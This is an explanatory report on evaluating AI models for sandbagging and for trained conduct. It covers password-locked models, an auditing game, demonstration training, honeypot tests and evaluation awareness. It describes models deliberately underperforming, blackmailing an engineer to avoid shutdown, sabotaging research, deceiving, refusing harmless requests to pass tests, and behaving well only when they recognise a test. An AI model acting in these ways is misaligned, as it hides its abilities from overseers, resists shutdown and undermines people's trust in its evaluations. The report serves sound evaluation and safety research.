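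The effect also depends on which random numbers the evaluator draws. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a small independent replication with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, found an improvement for some random draws but not others. Taylor and colleagues had typically seen a ratio of about 2 with models that were only prompted to sandbag. When they tried a variant of the method on two models trained to sandbag, the average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.04 on tasks where they did not. Adding noise is therefore an easy extra check on short tests, but a small improvement is weak evidence of sandbagging.

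### The auditing game

The most realistic trial of these methods so far is an auditing game that Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the research organization FAR.AI and Anthropic published in December 2025. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password, and three were honest. A blue team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were or how the red team had made them. The paper, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, covers ten methods in all, in three families that use the model's answers, its internal activity, or further training.

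In the first phase, the blue team had 160 working hours and could not train the models. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could train them on a few correct demonstrations. The table gives the team's estimated probability that each model was a sandbagger.

| Model | What it really was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one task | 93% | 49% |
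| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. After the first phase, the team was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. The team's probabilities are likely exaggerated, because to win it had to give every sandbagger at least 90% and every honest model at most 50%. Five models and one blue team are also too few to give reliable error rates.

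Some of the red team's concealment succeeded, but the false alarms are more instructive for an evaluator. The red team had given two honest models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages, and both people and automated readers tended to find them suspicious. One automated reader flagged Baobab's accuracy of 49.9% as possibly deliberate because it was so close to half. Yew was a small model that looked larger because it had extra layers that did nothing. The opposing team suspected it because it did worse than expected for its apparent size.

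Changing the prompt didn't help much in detecting sandbagging. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements in scores. Honest models sometimes improved as much as the sandbagging ones, and different models responded to different prompts.

The team also trained linear probes to distinguish a model's internal activity when it played an honest character from its activity when it played a dishonest one. These were arguably the best method of the first phase. They gave Cedar high deception scores on many tasks, but they didn't work on Oak and they reacted to harmless habits of speech. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

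### Training on one correct demonstration

Further training worked much better. For each test, the blue team took one task that a stronger model had solved correctly and repeatedly trained the suspect model on that solution. This restored Cedar's full performance on the tests where the team tried it. The team didn't have time to try it on the one test where Oak was underperforming, but when the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

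The gain is a poor measure of how much of a model's ability was hidden, since the password raised Oak's score on the same task by only 13 points. The rest of the gain must have come from the training or from how the blue team used it. The team kept the version that improved most on the test, and that selection adds to the gain.

Honest models also improved. Baobab, which was honest, gained 10 points on GPQA-Diamond, and the blue team still suspected it. A small model that the team knew to be honest gained 10 points on part of a reasoning test. Most models' scores at tic-tac-toe rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could win by copying the demonstration. This exposure gain shows that the demonstration must not contain the answers to the test.

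The demonstration also has to come from a task on which the model is underperforming. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score on computer security tasks by 17 points, because Cedar was underperforming almost everywhere. Oak was underperforming only on the security tasks, and demonstrations from other tests didn't raise its score on them. This is why the blue team wrongly lowered its suspicion of Oak in the second phase. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't raise any of their scores.

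Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train models on the tested task before measuring dangerous abilities. This approach makes sense when the decision depends on what the model can do. If a model can help with a cyberattack after seeing one demonstration, it needs safeguards whether it was hiding the ability or only needed a hint. But removing sandbagging won't by itself reveal that a developer has cheated or that a model is deceiving its evaluators.

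Earlier work supports the method and suggests where it might fail. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, 2024) found that a few good demonstrations were often enough to fully restore a hidden ability. Reinforcement learning often worked without demonstrations, as long as the evaluator could score the answers. The method may be unreliable when nobody can write a good demonstration, for instance because the model is better at the task than any person. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen good answers that the model gives at least occasionally.

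All these results come from models with an artificial lock. Taylor and colleagues warn that full performance might be harder to restore in a model that sandbags strategically without one. For example, the model could perform well during training and then underperform again afterwards.

### A procedure for the evaluator

The evaluator should start with quick checks for innocent explanations of a low score, then move on to training the model as soon as their access allows it.

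| Step | Access needed | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Read the failed answers and repeat the test with better prompts, tools and limits | Answers and records of the runs | Whether weak elicitation explains the score |
| Check for a score below chance, favoured positions and failures on easy questions | Answers, and question difficulties from other models | Whether the pattern of errors is suspicious |
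| Repeat questions the model has answered correctly, with and without a claim that a high score has consequences | Answers and control of the prompt | Whether the model is willing to underperform |
| Compare the model with its own earlier results | Old results or saved versions of the model | Whether its ability seems to have fallen |
| Add noise and apply probes | Weights | Further grounds for suspicion |
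| Train on correct demonstrations of the same task | Weights, or a service that fine-tunes the model | A score closer to the model's full ability |

For the last step, the evaluator should set aside a few questions for the demonstrations, decide in advance how long to train, and score the model on the remaining questions. A known honest model of similar ability should get the same training, so that the evaluator can subtract the ordinary benefit:

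excess gain = suspect's gain − honest model's gain

Suppose training raises the suspect from 30% to 62% on 200 questions and the honest model from 34% to 44%. The suspect's excess gain is 32 − 10 = 22 points. If we treat the four scores as independent, the margin of error is about 13 points, so the excess is unlikely to be due to chance. But the suspect may simply have learned more from the demonstration. Training a second honest model would show how much such gains vary. The 62% score is the one that matters for a decision about safeguards.

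If training doesn't raise the score, the evaluator has fairly good evidence that the model lacks the ability, provided that the demonstrations were good and the same method has restored a password-locked model's performance on a similar task. That trial is worth running first, because a method that can't recover an ability the evaluator has hidden is unlikely to recover one that somebody else has hidden.

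Outside evaluators often have only the model's answers. They can carry out the first three steps, and the fourth if someone has kept old results. A suspicious result from any of these steps may justify a demand for more access, and a below-chance score on well-balanced questions nearly proves that the model can answer more questions correctly than its score suggests. But these steps can't rule out a deliberately low score. If nothing looks suspicious, the evaluator can report, for example, that the model scored 40% with a stated harness, that the checks on its answers found nothing unusual, and that nobody was able to train it. A regulator should then treat the 40% as the least the model can do, allowing for chance, not as proof that it lacks a dangerous ability.

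## Tests of conduct: when the tested behaviour is itself trained

Some tests measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do, such as whether it deceives people, refuses dangerous requests or stays within its instructions. Developers should train models to behave well. If a developer trains a model to be more honest and its score on an honesty test then rises, the test has worked as intended. The score is misleading only if the model has learned to be honest in the test's scenarios but not elsewhere.

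Training on specific questions may be enough for a buyer who only needs those questions answered. But nobody can list in advance every situation in which a deployed model might lie or exceed its authority, and one serious lapse can matter more than thousands of proper refusals.

### What a developer may train on

The aim of a conduct test is the behaviour it measures, such as ignoring instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. A scenario is one situation that tests this behaviour, and a family is a group of scenarios that share a setting, a temptation and a way of presenting it. Developers can legitimately train a model towards the aim, but training on the scenarios or close copies of them produces exposure gain. Training on new scenarios that imitate a family is harder to judge, and two studies by researchers at Anthropic treat it in opposite ways.

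Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise ways to train small open models out of bad conduct such as deception. The agents had the name of each test that counted towards their score, a description of what it measured and the untrained model's result, but they never saw the test items. A monitoring model read their code and rejected methods that used test data in any form. The researchers also counted building training data to imitate a test as cheating. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and ten of the 39 involved such imitation.

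In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar in structure to a conduct test and deliberately trained models on them, a practice Chen and colleagues forbade. They disclosed this and then measured conduct with a different test as well. Such training becomes cheating when a developer hides it and presents the resulting score as evidence of good conduct in general.

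Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for some narrow problems, such as one particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules). In that case the test covers the whole problem. Their own test sampled a much broader failure, so training on it could stop the bad behaviour in the test without fixing its cause. A developer can tell the two cases apart by asking whether the problem would be solved if the model behaved well only in the tested scenarios. If not, the developer should keep those scenarios and imitations of them out of the training data, or use another test to judge the result.

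### A good score on familiar scenarios

Kutasov and colleagues imitated honeypots, which are scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. In the best-known one, a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In two others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows the average rate of misconduct in these three tests for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, after different kinds of extra training.

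| Extra training | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on scenarios similar to those in this test did not reduce misconduct in Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, a broader audit that Kutasov and colleagues had held out. A developer who saw only the 3% on the narrower test might have been satisfied. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer.

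Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were trained on scenarios of this kind. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. The comparison isn't clean, because Anthropic had also improved the rest of its safety training by the time of Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time. The perfect score is weaker evidence for Haiku 4.5 than for Opus 4.5, and readers know this only because Anthropic named the models that had trained on such scenarios.

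The last row of the table is more encouraging. In that training data, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the honeypots were an unseen family for the model. The model also did better in the broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their training data by honeypot score, so the best result probably includes some selection gain, and the audit is better evidence that the model's conduct improved.

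News coverage can also expose a model to a conduct test. Anthropic published the blackmail scenario in 2025, after it had collected the pretraining text for Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Models with later training data may have been trained on descriptions of the scenario and of how earlier models failed it.

### Why a random split is not enough

AILuminate, a test from the industry association MLCommons, measures how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to prompts about dangerous or illegal subjects. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones. MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool, and each has 1,000 prompts in each of 12 categories, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm. A tenth of the practice set is public, and developers can request the rest. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts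 that it can rotate into the hidden set to look for signs of overfitting.

This design is very good at detecting whether a developer has trained on the practice prompts. If a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to 1% of the practice prompts and 1.5% of the hidden ones, the half-point gap has a margin of error of only about 0.3 points. The true margin is somewhat larger because suppliers could write several prompts as variants of one original.

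The split is much less informative about conduct outside the test, because both sets contain the same families. The same three main suppliers wrote both, and in both the user either asks directly or tries a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. A chatbot that learned to recognize this style would do well on both sets, much as training on half of MuSR raised scores on the other half. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert attacker who adapts to a particular model would succeed far more often. In a preliminary study for later versions, an adaptive method from the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

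MLCommons also hides the group of models that judges the answers. A developer with access to this judge could use it to filter out every answer the judge would reject. The chatbot would then get a perfect score even though some of its answers were still unsafe.

### Holding back whole families

To find out whether good conduct carries over to new situations, the evaluator has to hold back whole families of scenarios. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 families of 50 scenarios each, gives the developer ten families chosen at random and keeps the other ten. The developer trains on imitations of the ten it has. The evaluator then tests the versions of the model from before and after this training.

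| Families | Misconduct before | Misconduct after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten that the developer had | 22% | 3% |
| Ten hidden ones | 20% | 15% |

Misconduct fell by 19 points in the familiar families and by 5 in the hidden ones, so only about a quarter of the improvement carried over. Without the earlier version of the model for comparison, the 15% might only mean that the hidden families were harder. If the developer won't supply that version, the evaluator can use a model that has trained on neither group, with the limits already described for clean models.

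The evaluator should treat each family's average as a single result when calculating the margin of error. Suppose that after training the averages vary with a standard deviation of 12 points among the hidden families and 3 points among the familiar ones. The standard error of the 12-point gap between 15% and 3% is then

√(12²/10 + 3²/10) ≈ 3.9 points,

and the 95% margin is about 9 points. Treating all 1,000 scenarios as independent would give a misleading 3.5. Doubling the number of families would cut the margin by about a third, while doubling the number of scenarios in each family would hardly change it.

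The hidden families should differ from the familiar ones in several ways but test the same behaviour. Chen and colleagues point out that a model may lie under pressure or because it was told to, and training that stops one kind of lying may not stop the other. A hidden family that tests a different problem would make good training look as if it worked only on the familiar tests. For their own hidden tests, Chen and colleagues changed the scenarios (new games in a test of power seeking), the subject (a different dataset for unsupported claims) or the format (an agent with tools instead of a chat).

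The format matters because almost all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues say this was enough for models used mainly for chat, but not for models that act through tools. Small changes in wording can matter too. In a research-sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Evaluators should therefore run each scenario under several names and phrasings.

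A refusal test needs harmless requests that resemble each family of dangerous ones, because otherwise a model can pass by refusing everything. When agents in the Chen study optimized for the refusal test HarmBench, the methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap to a perfect score, while those that passed closed 28.6%. In the worst case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, and the check required at least 58%. AILuminate counts only unacceptable answers, so a chatbot that refused every prompt would get the top grade. Its rules discourage developers from tuning a system to refuse the tested topics selectively, and MLCommons may exclude those who do.

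### Separate tests for optimizing, choosing and judging

Chen and colleagues kept the tests that guided training apart from those that judged it. For each of ten kinds of misconduct, the agents optimized three to five tests. The result on each was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − untrained model's score) / (perfect score − untrained model's score)

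The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, and it was zero if a method failed to improve on any one test. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but an overall score of zero. The agents therefore had to find methods that worked on all the tests.

The researchers then chose the leading method that did best on a further test, which the agents had not been told about. Because this hidden test influenced the choice, they based the final judgment on a separate audit with the open-source tool Petri. In a Petri audit, one model invents a new scenario and talks to the tested model, and a judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (best) to 10.

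Gains from optimizing for a single test mostly did not carry over to other tests. One team of agents had only one prompt injection test, in which a model must ignore instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but it closed only 2.0% on a second test and made conduct worse on a third, widening the gap by 11.9%. Three more teams each optimized for one refusal test. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap, depending on the test, but each team's winning method produced practically no average improvement on three held-out refusal tests.

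With several tests to optimize, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten kinds of misconduct. Audit scores also improved in almost every case, but not always by much. For prompt injection, the audit score fell from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception, it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way to the best possible score. Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap on the tests they optimized. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the audit counts the worst moment of each conversation, but someone who saw only the 85% figure would expect much better conduct than the audit found.

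A mid-ranked method did about as well as the winner in the deception audit (5.4). Optimizing beyond that point may have raised test scores without improving conduct. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because they audited only four methods for each of two kinds of misconduct.

The tests were also less independent than they could have been. The hidden test of power seeking came from the same collection of games as two of the optimized tests. A Claude model devised the training methods, and another Claude model ran and judged the audits, so the two may share blind spots. In a later experiment, agents trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, optimizing for its score on Petri audits. The best result was 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the audits could no longer serve as an independent check because the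 agents had optimized for them.

### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, it will also pass hidden families that look like tests. Sandbagging can depend on the same recognition.

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the document describing how it tested the model), Anthropic reported that this model is significantly more likely than earlier ones to mention that it is being tested. The model's internal activity also appears to differ between most tests and real use. Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far, but considers the trend worth watching closely.

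A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, then

misconduct when it doesn't recognize the test = measured misconduct / (1 − share of runs in which it does).

Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of all runs, but never when it recognizes that it is being tested. If it writes in 60% of runs that it is probably being tested, its rate of misbehaviour in the other runs is 4/0.4, or 10%. If it silently recognizes the test in half of those, the rate in the remaining runs is 20%. Excluding only the runs in which a model mentions a test can therefore understate how often it misbehaves when it doesn't recognize one. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation in a post about its own audits, saying that it chose its main examples from runs in which the model didn't mention a test, but that this is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

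An artificial scenario can also make conduct look worse than it is. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treated the blackmail prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do. The rate of misconduct in an obviously invented scenario could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in ordinary use.

Evaluators can measure the effect by writing each scenario in two versions with the same temptation. One has the usual signs of a test, such as a tiny invented company and incriminating evidence in the first email. The other resembles real work, with irrelevant messages, half-finished tasks and dull file names. If the model behaves better in the first version, it may be reacting to the test. Evaluators can analyse the results with the paired comparison described for reworded items.

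To check the realistic version, the evaluator can mix test records with records of real use, included with the users' consent, and ask people and a separate model to pick out the tests. They should do little better than chance. This is hard to achieve, and Anthropic says in the same post that simulated deployments are never perfect replicas. Developers should also avoid training a model not to mention tests, because that would remove the most visible sign of recognition while the model might still recognize the test.

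### Saying which tests guided training

A reader can't interpret a conduct score without knowing how the developer used the test.

| How the developer used the test | What a pass supports |
|---|---|
| It trained on the scenarios or on imitations of them | The model has learned these scenarios |
| It used the scores to choose training data or a version of the model | Good conduct in these families, with some selection gain |
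| It ran the test only after fixing the final version, on families unlike the training data | Good conduct in similar situations, unless the model recognized the test |
| The same, and the scenarios were hard to tell from ordinary use | Good conduct in similar situations, with less doubt about recognition |

Haiku 4.5's result on the blackmail test belongs in the first row, the hidden tests in the Chen study in the second, and the final Petri audits of the chosen methods in the third.

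In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties. To judge how reassuring this is, a reader would have to place each conduct test behind the statement in one of these rows. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that a system card is authoritative about the procedure a developer says it followed, but isn't independent evidence that one model is safer than another.

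The keeper of a test can make disclosure a condition of taking it. Under AILuminate's rules, the system a company advertises must match the one MLCommons tested, including its instructions and safety filters, and violations can lead to a permanent ban. In an appendix on ways the test could fail, Ghosh and colleagues list a possible further requirement that developers disclose how they trained to maximize their scores and disclaim any result for which they tuned the system to the sample prompts. A keeper should ask for this statement before running the test, while the developer doesn't yet know which scores it will have to explain.
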